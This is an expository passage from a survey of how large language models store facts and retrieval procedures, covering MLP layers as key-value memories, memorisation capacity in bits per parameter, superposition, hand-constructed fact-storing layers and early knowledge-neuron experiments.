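# Stored facts and learned algorithms in large language models

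## Stored facts, retrieval procedures and what it means to generalise

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When a user asks for the capital of France, the model produces "Paris", which it must have learned from its training text because nothing in the word "France" implies it. When a user asks for the sum of two long numbers, the model can answer correctly even if that sum appears nowhere in the training text. The first answer depends on a stored fact and the second on a learned rule, but both depend on the same large collection of numbers inside the network, and nobody labels which numbers serve which purpose. If the facts could be separated from the rest of the network, engineers could correct or replace them without affecting anything else the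 model does.

### How a language model turns text into a prediction

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and a program picks one of the likely tokens and appends it to the text. This repeats until the answer is complete. The model calculates the probabilities using numbers called parameters, or weights. 3Blue1Brown, Grant Sanderson's mathematics education site, compares training to tuning the dials on a large machine. The training program repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in the training text.

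Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that alternates two kinds of layer. Most research on their inner workings uses the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out. Each token position carries a running vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. It starts as a vector that stands for the token itself. Every layer reads the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so at any depth the vector equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, writes one block of the transformer as two additions, leaving out a step that rescales the vector:

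h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention layers move information between positions. In "Michael Jordan plays", an attention layer can copy information about "Michael" into the residual stream at "Jordan". The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron, and also called the feed-forward layer) cannot do this, because it processes each position separately. Its formula is

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

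Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and σ is a simple function that, in the original design, turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of W₁ measures how well the incoming vector matches one pattern, and applying σ to the result gives the activation of one neuron. Each neuron has a corresponding column in W₂, which the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the neuron's activation.

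Sanderson (2024), in *How might LLMs store facts*, gives the figures for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Its residual stream has 12,288 dimensions, each of its 96 MLP layers has just under 50,000 neurons, and the MLP layers together hold about two thirds of all the parameters. Newer models vary the design. DeepSeek-V3, for example, splits each MLP layer into many smaller ones and uses only a few of them for any given token. A single neuron usually doesn't represent just one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer.

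In the last step, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the full expression. The model can therefore output a stored fact only if some layer has added a vector to the residual stream that raises the score of the right token.

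### Facts and the procedure that returns them

In this literature, a fact is a triple of a subject, a relation and an attribute. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) uses the example (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). A collection of such triples is a lookup table, which lists inputs with their outputs and contains nothing about inputs that are not on the list.

A table does not answer questions unaided. Something has to work out from "Which city is the seat of the French government?" that the subject is France and the relation is "capital", find the matching entry and return its attribute. That computation is the retrieval procedure. If the two are separate, one can write

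answer = A(question; D)

where D is the table of facts and A is the retrieval procedure. In an ordinary database the division is plain to see: D is a file on disk, A is a program, and the same program works on any file in the right format.

The formula is trivially true of every neural network. For a transformer, D can be the complete set of weights and A the fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. The formula becomes informative only with a test of whether D and A are separate. The test is to replace the facts in D, so that the capital of France becomes Lyon and the capital of Japan becomes Osaka, while leaving A unchanged. If A returns the new attributes without further training on them, the separation is real. If A fails, or works only after retraining, some of what looked like procedure was specific to the old facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai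 and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on a small transformer, whose frozen MLP layer returned the new facts with substantial accuracy.

Inspecting a single weight matrix will not show whether it acts as a table or a procedure, as Beckmann (2026) explains in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*. Multiplying a vector by a matrix can be described either as detecting a pattern across many inputs for each output, or as using each input to retrieve a stored row of numbers, and the result is the same. Beckmann suggests measuring how far one input dominates each output, reasoning that a single input should dominate in retrieval but not in pattern detection, but does not test the measure. Until such a measure works, the evidence has to come from changing parts of a network and observing the effect on its answers.

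### Memorisation, generalisation and rules with exceptions

A task needs a table when it is pure memorisation. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, in a series of posts on how language models recall facts, defined a pure memorisation task as one where seen examples don't help with unseen ones, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help someone name Donovan Mitchell's team. At most, they can use the known examples to make a guess weighted by how many players each team has.

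Generalisation, by contrast, means using regularities in the training data to answer correctly on inputs that were not in it. A person who has learned how to add from a few hundred sums can do a sum that was not among them.

Many tasks fall between the two, and Google DeepMind's example is the English plural. Adding "s" to a noun gives the right answer most of the time, even for unfamiliar nouns, but it can't turn "child" into "children". In terms of the formula, A is "return the listed form if the noun is in D, and otherwise add s", and D holds only the exceptions. In the swap test, if we change the entry for "child" to "childer", the procedure returns the new form and still adds "s" to nouns outside D. Such an exception differs from noise because "children" is the correct plural every time, so a model that treated it as a random departure from the rule, and predicted it with only modest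 probability, would be wrong.

A second kind of intermediate case involves two correlated facts about the same subject. If most blue points in a data set are circles and most red points are crosses, storing colour and shape together takes less room than storing each separately, even though neither can be predicted from a point's position. Real facts are often correlated in this way. For example, knowing a person's birthplace makes it easier to guess their native language. The task that the Google DeepMind team studied, matching athletes to their sports, was almost pure memorisation, but not quite, because the last token of a name alone allowed better guesses than chance.

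A correct answer to a factual question usually involves both memorisation and generalisation. The model has to memorise the attribute, because it can't derive "Paris" from anything else, but the retrieval procedure has to work for wordings of the question that never occurred in training. It therefore makes sense to ask about A and D separately, even when the output is a single word.

### The cost in bits

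A rule and a table for the same task differ in length. Addition modulo 113, for example, means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Researchers often use this task because Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer learns it. Each number runs from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs to add. Each answer is one of 113 values and takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits to record, so the complete table takes about 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes.

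The rule is far shorter than the table. In Python it is `(a + b) % 113`, which is 13 characters, or 104 bits at 8 bits per character. Running the rule also requires a Python interpreter, which is long, but its length doesn't depend on the modulus. With a modulus of 1,009, the table grows to more than 10 million bits, while the rule grows by one character.

Suppose a table of the same size is filled with random answers. There are 113 to the power 12,769 such tables, or roughly 2 to the power 87,000, and too few short programs to produce them all. Each program can produce only one table, so fewer than one random table in 500,000 has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the table itself. For practically all of them, the shortest description is the full list of answers.

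An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method exists for computing it. Finding a short description of a table proves that it has one, but it is generally impossible to prove that a particular table has none, and a list that looks arbitrary may follow a rule that nobody has found.

A network pays for these bits in parameters. How many it needs depends on the experiment:

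| Measurement | Data | Bits per parameter | Parameters for a random 87,000-bit table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random token sequences | about 3.6 | about 24,000 |
| *Physics of Language Models* | synthetic facts | about 2 | about 44,000 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | random labels | about 0.8 | about 110,000 |

The first row comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, and the last from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which used small transformers. The last row is well below the 2 to 4 bits that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives as the range in the earlier literature, so the conversion into parameters is rough. As a rough guide, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter, which *Physics of Language Models* estimates to be more than the knowledge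 in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

Morris and colleagues also apply the idea to single items of training data. Suppose the training text contains the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" with its 31-digit answer. If those digits were random they would cost about 103 bits to store. A model that reproduces them may have stored them, or it may have multiplied. Getting a model to output a string therefore does not prove that it memorised the string. Their measure compares two description lengths for an item x:

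memorised bits = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference, model)

The first term is the description length of x given a reference model of how such data arise, and the second is its length given the trained model as well. If the reference model can already do arithmetic, it predicts the digits of 2¹⁰⁰, so the difference is close to zero.

The measure's result depends on the reference. For random data, Morris and colleagues use the true source, which they know. For ordinary text, they use a larger model of the same family, trained on much more data, which has also memorised plenty of facts. The larger model will predict "Paris" after "The capital of France is", so the measure counts the smaller model's ability to do the same as generalisation, although no rule would produce that answer. The measure does well at isolating what a model has retained about a particular data set, but it does not separate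 facts from rules.

### Why a finite list cannot settle the matter

A system that answers all 12,769 sums modulo 113 correctly could be using either a table or a rule, because any function over a finite list of inputs can be written as a table of inputs and outputs. Google DeepMind makes the same point about the parts of a network. If a neuron has activation 3 on "LeBron James" and 1 on "Aaron Judge", one can describe it exactly by listing its activation for every name, and the network's output is then a combination of such lists. This description is correct whether the network has memorised or generalises.

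Even an entire language model can be described as a table. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) treats a model as a system with a finite number of states, one for each text that fits into its input window, and a fixed set of next-token probabilities for each state. If each state is a row, *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) puts the table's size at about T^K rows, for a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 1,000, the number of rows has 4,700 digits. Most rows are for gibberish that no one would type, but the number of sensible texts also grows exponentially with the window's length. No computer could store such a table, and no training text could fill it in.

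The table is a fair description of one transformer. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which converts a token to a vector and the vector straight into scores for the next token. It has no access to earlier words, so the best it can do is approximate a table of which token tends to follow which, with "Obama" likely after "Barack". Even so, its weights are more compact than the full table. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, while two matrices with vectors of 768 dimensions hold about 77 million numbers in total. This compression is possible because many words have similar successors, but it loses some accuracy.

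A rule and a table differ in how they handle inputs that the table doesn't list, and in how long their descriptions are. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the sums modulo 113, about 3,830 of them. The network then got nearly 100% of the other 8,900 or so right. A table of the training sums would have no entry for these, and guessing would be right once in 113 times.

The sums seen in training do not determine the answers to unseen ones. A program that adds correctly on the training pairs and returns zero on all others fits the training data perfectly, but it is less plausible than the short rule because its description must also specify which pairs were in training. A counting argument also favours the short rule. The 3,830 training answers contain about 26,000 bits, and there are only around 2^105 programs of 104 bits or fewer, so the chance that any of them would match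 that many arbitrary answers is negligible. When a rule that short does match, the answers almost certainly have a regular source, and the rule has probably captured it.

### A network built entirely from lookup tables

Chatterjee (2018), in *Learning and Memorization*, tested whether tables can handle unseen inputs by building a machine made only of lookup tables. The task was to sort images of handwritten digits into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. Each image had 28 × 28 = 784 black or white pixels, and there were 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

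A single table for this task would need 2 to the power 784 rows, one for each possible image. With 60,000 examples, nearly all of the rows would stay empty, and the output for a new image would be only a guess. Chatterjee instead used five layers of 1,024 small tables each, followed by one final table for the output. Each table in the first layer took 8 randomly chosen pixels as input, and each later table took the outputs of 8 randomly chosen tables in the layer before. Chatterjee fixed these connections when building the network. A table with 8 inputs has 256 rows. To fill in a row, the program counted how many training images with that pattern belonged to each group and recorded the more common group, breaking ties at random. Training consisted only of filling in the rows, without gradually adjusting weights or searching for a better solution.

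The network classified 89% of the training images correctly and 87% of the test images, where guessing would give 50%. Chatterjee then varied the number of inputs to each table, and repeated the experiment with the training labels shuffled at random:

| Inputs per table | Rows per table | Training images per row (average) | Real labels: training / test | Shuffled labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
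| 2 | 4 | 15,000 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.51 / 0.53 |
| 8 | 256 | 234 | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.60 / 0.51 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 15 | 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.51 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 4 | 1.00 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.51 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.9 | 1.00 / 0.66 | 0.98 / 0.52 |

The third column largely explains the others. A pattern of 8 pixels recurs in many images, so its row summarises hundreds of examples, and a new image will almost always match a row that isn't empty. With 16 inputs there are more rows than training images, so many rows are empty or rest on a single image, and the small tables begin to have the same problem as the giant one. With shuffled labels there is nothing to generalise from, and test accuracy stays at chance however well the network fits its training data.

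The network was a mediocre image classifier. It scored 90% on unseen images, compared with 98% for a conventional neural network and 97% for copying the label of the most similar training image. On a harder task with colour photographs, the tables scored 63% and a conventional network scored 71%. Scoring 90% on unseen images is still generalisation by the definition above, even though every component is a list of inputs with outputs. Whether a system memorises or generalises therefore depends on the whole system and its task, and cannot be inferred from the parts. The same caution applies to language models. Finding something like a lookup table in one layer would not show that the whole model only looks things up, and a retrieval procedure that handles new questions could itself consist of small tables.

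Chatterjee left open why the construction works, and counting bits does not explain it. The version with 8 inputs per table has 5,121 tables of 256 rows, or about 1.3 million bits, more than twenty times the 60,000 bits in the training labels. Chatterjee checked the standard mathematical bound on the gap between training and test accuracy, which depends on how many different networks are possible. The bound is 0.34 for tables with 2 inputs and doubles with every 2 further inputs, so at 8 inputs it exceeds 1, the largest gap possible, and is uninformative. A description much shorter than the data, like the one for sums modulo 113, is a good reason to expect correct answers on unseen inputs, but a system with no such description can also answer them correctly.

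## How an MLP layer can hold a table of facts

The formula for an MLP layer can also be read as a lookup, with one table entry per neuron. Write kᵢ for the input weights of neuron i (a row of W₁) and vᵢ for its output weights (a column of W₂). Leaving out the constants, the layer computes

y = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the incoming vector and y is what the layer adds to the residual stream. The vector kᵢ is the neuron's key and vᵢ is its value. The dot product x · kᵢ measures how well the input matches the key. For two vectors of length 1, it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If x encodes a question about the capital of France and one key matches it, that neuron activates and adds its value, which can raise the score of "Paris". Whether real models store facts this way is a matter for experiments on trained networks, but the formula shows that they could.

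Huang, Nichani and colleagues constructed such a layer by hand in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026). They gave every subject, relation and answer its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and encoded a question as the sum of its subject and relation vectors, such as France + capital. Each subject-answer pair has its own neuron. The neuron's key is the subject's vector plus the vectors of all relations that link the pair, and its value is the answer's vector. The neuron squares its input instead of applying σ.

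For the question France + capital, the neuron for (France, Paris) matches both parts and gives Paris a score of 2² = 4. Rome gets 1 from the neuron for (France, Rome), which matches only "France", and 1 from the neuron for (Italy, Rome), which matches only "capital", so Paris scores higher, 4 to 2. Without the squaring, the two cities would tie at 2.

This design is very wasteful. Huang and colleagues use three neurons per subject-answer pair, so that the layer can also fill in a missing subject or relation. With 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers, the layer needs 3 million neurons. Keeping all the vectors at right angles takes more than 2,000 dimensions, so the layer has about 12 billion weights. With ten relations, it would hold 10,000 facts, or only about 100,000 bits. Huang and colleagues chose the design to simplify their proofs, and they note that overlapping vectors would need far fewer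 parameters.

### What happens when keys overlap

The effect of overlap is easiest to see in a memory with no neurons at all, only one matrix:

W = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

The term vᵢkᵢᵀ is a matrix that turns any input x into (x · kᵢ) vᵢ. Multiplying x by W therefore gives the key-value formula without σ. Researchers call this a linear associative memory.

Suppose a memory with two-dimensional keys stores three facts. The keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have the answer X, and the key (0.6, 0.8) has the answer Y, where X and Y are perpendicular vectors of length 1. When the query is the third key, its own entry gives Y a score of 1. The query also matches the first key by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, and both matches add to X, so X scores 1.4 and the memory wrongly returns X.

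| Query | Right answer | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Y with an extra neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | X | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1) | X | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Y | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |

No other W would work either, because a matrix's output for (0.6, 0.8) is always 0.6 times its output for the first key plus 0.8 times its output for the second. If both outputs favour X, so does this weighted sum.

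Adding one neuron fixes the memory. Its key is (0.6, 0.8), its constant is −0.9 and its value is 10Y, so it activates only when the match exceeds 0.9. On the third key the match is 1, so the activation is 0.1 and the neuron adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 to Y, which now has the higher score, 2 to 1.4. On the other two keys the match is 0.6 or 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the neuron adds nothing, whereas a matrix responds in proportion to a partial match.

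When a query partly matches the keys of other stored facts, those facts add unwanted values to the output, which is called interference. Keys at right angles to each other would prevent interference, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d such keys. To store more, a memory must use overlapping directions, which causes some interference. Storing facts in overlapping directions is called superposition.

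### How many facts fit

Interference is mild when there are many dimensions. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a d × d matrix can store about d² facts, or about one per weight, if the keys and values point in random directions. This estimate leaves out factors that grow with the logarithm of the number of facts.

A rough calculation shows where d² comes from. Two random directions in d dimensions have a dot product of around ±1/√d. A stored fact disturbs the score of an unrelated answer by the product of two such overlaps, one between the keys and one between the values, which is around 1/d. Because their signs are random, the disturbances from N stored facts add up to about √N/d.

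For d = 1,000 and N = 20,000, this comes to 0.14, while the right answer scores about 1. Even the highest of the 20,000 wrong scores will typically be about 0.6, so the memory returns nearly every fact correctly. If the keys had to be at right angles, it could hold only 1,000 facts. At a million facts, the disturbance reaches 1 and recall breaks down. The logarithm appears because the right answer must outscore every wrong one, and the highest wrong score tends to rise with the number of candidates.

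The theorem assumes that no two keys share an answer. When keys do, as with X in the example, their values overlap completely and they interfere much more strongly. Nichani and colleagues note that capacity can then fall to about d.

For an MLP layer with m neurons, they proved a capacity of about m × d facts, again up to logarithmic factors. The layer has 2md weights, so capacity is still roughly proportional to parameters, but widening the layer now adds capacity without widening the residual stream. In the proof, they set the input weights at random and calculate the output weights from the facts. This layer behaves approximately like a linear memory that first raises every match to some power. A high power shrinks partial matches and leaves exact ones at 1. In the three-fact example, cubing the matches gives X a score of 0.6³ + 0.8³ = 0.73 against 1 for Y, so the memory answers correctly.

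Nichani and colleagues also trained both kinds of memory and looked for the largest set of facts that each could recall with at least 99% accuracy. The number of parameters needed to store N facts grew in proportion to N log N, as the theory predicts. Little improvement on this is possible, because N facts, each with M equally likely answers, take N log₂ M bits to write down. Some earlier constructions memorise N items with only about √N parameters, but each parameter needs about √N bits of precision. A parameter count is therefore meaningful only if the precision of each parameter is limited.

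Attention layers can also store facts. Nichani and colleagues gave a one-layer transformer sequences in which a subject and a relation were hidden among irrelevant tokens. They proved that it can answer every question if either its MLP layer or its attention layer has enough parameters for the table. In training experiments, they could also make one layer smaller and the other larger with little loss of accuracy. *Physics of Language Models* reports that removing every MLP layer from larger models left the capacity per parameter unchanged when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but cut it by a factor of more than 1.5 when each appeared 100 times. We therefore cannot infer which layers hold a model's facts from how many facts it holds.

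### What the measurements count as a bit

The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter come from experiments that measured different things. *Physics of Language Models* counts the bits needed to specify the random choices behind a set of invented biographies. The generating program picked each person's birth city from 200 possibilities, which is worth log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits, and each employer from 263, worth 8 bits. Together with birth date, university, major and gender, this comes to 47.6 bits per person, plus some bits for the name. The city of work adds nothing because it follows from the employer, and the wording of the sentences doesn't count. The measure subtracts any uncertainty that remains in the model's answers.

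Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters all stored at most about 2 bits of factual information per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Reaching this capacity took 1,000 exposures to each fact, and with 100 exposures it fell to 1 bit per parameter. Rounding each trained parameter to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, so about a quarter of those bits held facts. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

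A model's capacity for facts also depends on what else is in the training text. When seven eighths of the text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell 20-fold. Adding a special token before the useful passages, much as a web address might mark a reliable site, reduced the drop to 2-fold.

Morris and colleagues instead used strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains 11 bits of information, so each string contains 704. They measured how much of a string a model had memorised by how many fewer bits were needed to describe the string using the model. The total memorised by a model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings.

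Partial knowledge also counts under this measure. A model that raises the probability of the correct token from 1 in 2,048 to only 1 in 2 still gains 10 of the 11 bits. Using 32 bits per parameter instead of 16 raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so the extra precision mostly went unused.

The number of exposures also differed. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on 2,048 strings at a time, so a model at its limit of 36,000 strings saw each one about 57,000 times. That may partly explain the difference from the 2 bits measured after 1,000 exposures. Even the same procedure can give a different result. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* applied it to random labels and got a figure of 0.8.

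In all these experiments, capacity grows roughly linearly with the number of parameters, and only the slope differs. Estimates for real facts are uncertain because the slope is uncertain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites one estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

### Writing facts into a layer without training

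If an MLP layer can hold a table, it should be possible to calculate its weights directly from the facts. Nichani and colleagues' proof does this, but the resulting layers are much larger than trained ones. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, found a more compact method at Stanford. They used a gated MLP layer, a variant common in current models, which multiplies two readings of the input:

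MLP(x) = B (σ(Gx) ⊙ Ax)

G, A and B are matrices of weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The factor σ(Gx) is the gate, which controls how much of each entry of Ax gets through.

In their simplest example, every key has a 1 in position i, a −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, and the layer has to return a number h(i, j) for each key. G copies the input unchanged, and σ turns negative numbers into zero. For the key (1, −1, 0), the gate is (1, 0, 0), so only the first row of A contributes to the output, giving A₁₁ − A₁₂. Setting A₁₁ to 0 and A₁₂ to −h(1, 2) makes the output h(1, 2). The 1 in the key selects a row of A and the −1 selects a column, so A is the table with its signs reversed. With 1,000 dimensions, the table holds 999,000 numbers.

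Keys in a real model do not have such a tidy form, and an answer is a long vector, not a single number. The general method deals with this in four steps:

1. Shorten the answers. Draw a random matrix D and use it to compress each answer's direction into a code of m numbers. Multiplying the code by D restores the direction approximately. By a theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss, m need only grow with the logarithm of the number of answers for each restored vector to give its own answer the highest score.
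2. Choose the gates at random. Fill G with random numbers and calculate σ(Gk) for every key k. Different keys open the gates by different amounts.
3. Solve for A. Once the gates are fixed, each number in the output code is a weighted sum of unknown entries of A. For F facts, this gives F linear equations for each position in the code. A separate block of neurons handles each position, and the equations have an exact solution for almost any keys if the block has at least F entries of A to adjust.
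4. Restore the answers. Build D into the output matrix B, so that the layer turns each code back into a full-length vector.

Each position in the code uses about 2F parameters, half in A and half in G. Since the code's length grows as log F, the total grows as F log F, as does the theoretical minimum. Writing out full answer vectors in step 3 would have multiplied 2F by the number of dimensions instead of by the code's length. The method works for any assignment of answers to keys, including a random one, so the result is purely a lookup table. The layer still produces an output for a key outside the list, but nothing in the method makes that output correct.

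In step 1, the best vector to output can differ from the answer's own vector. If two answers' vectors point the same way and one is twice as long, outputting the shorter vector gives its answer a score of 1 and the other a score of 2, so the wrong answer is selected. Outputting the negative of the shorter vector gives scores of −1 and −2, so the right answer wins. Dugan and colleagues calculate the best direction for each answer and measure how clearly it separates that answer from the rest. They call the worst case over all answers decodability, and it predicted the required size of both constructed and trained layers (R² above 0.97). The number of facts a layer can hold therefore depends partly on how the rest of the model arranges its answer vectors.

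With randomly directed keys and answers, the constructed layers needed between 5 and 150 times fewer parameters than those of Nichani and colleagues. Layers trained in the ordinary way needed about 20 times fewer than the constructed layers. When Dugan and colleagues kept the two-part design, which writes a short code and then expands it, but trained both parts, the gap shrank to about 4 times. Most of the gap therefore comes from the random choices in the construction rather than from the design itself.

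Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, simplified the method by returning to the linear memory. They fill A and G with random numbers and leave out σ, so the layer first computes the features φ(x) = Ax ⊙ Gx. The output matrix is B = Σᵢ vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ, the linear memory's formula with φ(kᵢ) in place of kᵢ. Multiplying two random readings of the input roughly squares each match. In a large space, this reduces a typical overlap of 0.03 to about 0.001. Squaring isn't quite enough in the three-fact example, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1 and X ties with Y.

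They prove that, for randomly directed keys and answers, the margin (the right answer's score minus the highest wrong score) is at least

1 − C √(F log F / (md))

where C is a constant. The second term is interference, and it stays below 1 as long as the number of parameters grows in proportion to F log F. A refined version, which calculates A and G from the facts instead of drawing them at random, still needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained layer.

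The paper's title refers to a broader theorem. Under a mild condition, and after a suitable rescaling of its features, any MLP layer can be rewritten exactly as a memory of this kind, built from a list of the layer's own inputs and outputs. The theorem would also apply to a layer that had learned to add numbers. Like the fact that any function on a finite list can be written as a table, it does not show whether a particular layer has memorised its answers.

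### Facts that the rest of the model can use

In a transformer, the MLP layer rarely receives an exact key, because the attention layer mixes in information from other tokens. In the repaired three-fact memory, Y beats X by 0.6 on the exact key (0.6, 0.8). If the query shifts to (0.8, 0.6), its match with the third key drops to 0.96, and the extra neuron adds only 0.6 to Y. Y then scores 1.56 and X scores 1.4, a margin of 0.16. A slightly larger shift would produce the wrong answer.

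Garcia and colleagues found the same effect in a one-layer transformer that had to pick out one key among irrelevant tokens and return its value. They inserted trained MLP layers of different widths. Once a layer was wide enough, it returned the right value for every exact key by a small margin, but the transformer kept making mistakes until that margin was well above zero. A layer that is correct on exact keys may therefore still have too small a margin to work reliably inside a transformer.

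Packing in more facts can make the problem worse. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues increased capacity by rescaling the answer vectors to spread them out, but the resulting layers reacted more sharply to small changes in the input, and transformers used them less reliably. They also had to restrict the transformer to get it to use a constructed layer. They removed the residual connections so that information could not bypass the layer, and froze part of the attention layer so that it could not store the facts itself. These results show that a transformer can use a constructed table, but under conditions that ordinary language models don't meet.

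### Trained layers still hold more

The capacity theorems show that good weights exist, but not that training will find them. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a one-layer transformer that has to find one informative token in a sequence and return its label. For short sequences, the model reached near-optimal storage in a few training steps, with little more data than is needed to include every token once. For longer sequences, it needed either more dimensions or more examples. Superposition saves parameters, but the interference also makes it harder for the model to learn which token matters.

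Even so, training stores facts more densely than anyone has managed by calculating the weights directly. In an open challenge, researchers try to close this gap by writing the weights of a small network by hand. The network must return a label for two input tokens. The pairs and their labels are random, so there is no rule to learn. The hidden layer has fewer neurons than there are possible input tokens, so there aren't enough for each token to have its own.

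The hand-coded solution that accompanies the challenge assigns each label a set of neurons, and these sets may overlap. Its input weights keep all of a label's neurons at zero on every pair with that label. Each neuron has a negative output weight for the labels it belongs to. The correct label therefore scores exactly zero, while a wrong label scores below zero if any of its neurons is active. A mistake can occur only when all of a wrong label's neurons are also at zero.

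At 90% accuracy, a trained network stores about 9.7 times as many facts as this hand-coded network of the same size. Both capacities grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters at that accuracy, but if perfect accuracy is required, the hand-coded network falls further behind as the networks grow. A fully trained network stores about 3.5 times as many facts as a hybrid that keeps the hand-coded input weights and trains only the output weights. Training the output weights therefore increases capacity almost threefold, and the rest of the gap must come from how training sets the input weights.

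Interference and superposition explain why a table can fit into so few parameters, but they do not yet explain how a trained network stores several times more facts than the best hand-written one. Matching that capacity by hand would not settle how trained networks do it, because very different weights can store the same table. For example, if the hidden layer has one more neuron than there are input tokens, a simple construction can store every possible pair with only two active neurons per pair, and it looks nothing like a trained network. The hand-coded solution to the challenge also differs visibly from trained weights, since it identifies a label by which neurons are inactive, while trained networks appear to use which neurons are active.

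## The evidence that facts are stored in particular MLP layers

An MLP layer can hold a table of facts, but this does not show that trained language models use their MLP layers that way. Between 2020 and 2022, experiments on trained models seemed to trace facts to particular neurons and layers, and researchers learned to insert new facts by changing a single weight matrix. Later work confirmed part of this, but also showed that an edit can succeed in a layer where the original fact does not appear to be stored.

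### What makes a neuron activate

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) investigated what the keys of a trained model's neurons match in practice. They took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer, and picked 10 neurons at random from every layer. For each of these 160 neurons, they calculated the activation on every opening stretch of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 stretches with the highest activations. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

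They found at least one pattern for every neuron. A neuron in layer 1 activated on text ending in the word "substitutes". One in layer 6 activated on military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 activated on text about television shows, whatever the last word was. Patterns in layers 1 to 9 mostly concerned wording, while those in higher layers more often concerned the topic.

The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues applied the model's final matrix to each neuron's output weights to find the highest-scoring token. They then compared that token with the next word in the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but in the upper layers they matched up to 3.5% of the time, a low rate but thousands of times what chance would predict.

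Single neurons also rarely determined what a layer predicted. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its neurons. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was often a very common word, such as "the" or "of". These results are consistent with a memory that adds up many partial matches. They provide little evidence about whether the layers store facts, because Geva and colleagues did not test whether any neuron stored a fact such as the capital of France, and a layer that had learned only grammar and style could produce similar results.

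### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts directly. They used BERT, an early transformer that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it, and tested it on 27,738 facts with about nine wordings each. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they gave each neuron a score:

score of neuron i = aᵢ × (average of ∂P/∂aᵢ as the activation rises from 0 to aᵢ)

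Here aᵢ is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of "Dublin". The derivative ∂P/∂aᵢ measures how much a slight increase in the activation would raise P. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons whose score was at least a fifth of the highest on most wordings of the same fact. They reasoned that this would remove neurons that respond to a particular phrasing and leave those that express the fact.

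This left an average of 4.1 "knowledge neurons" per fact, out of nearly 37,000 in the model. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.2 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.1 for two facts with different relations. The number per fact is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold for each relation until the average fell between 2 and 5.

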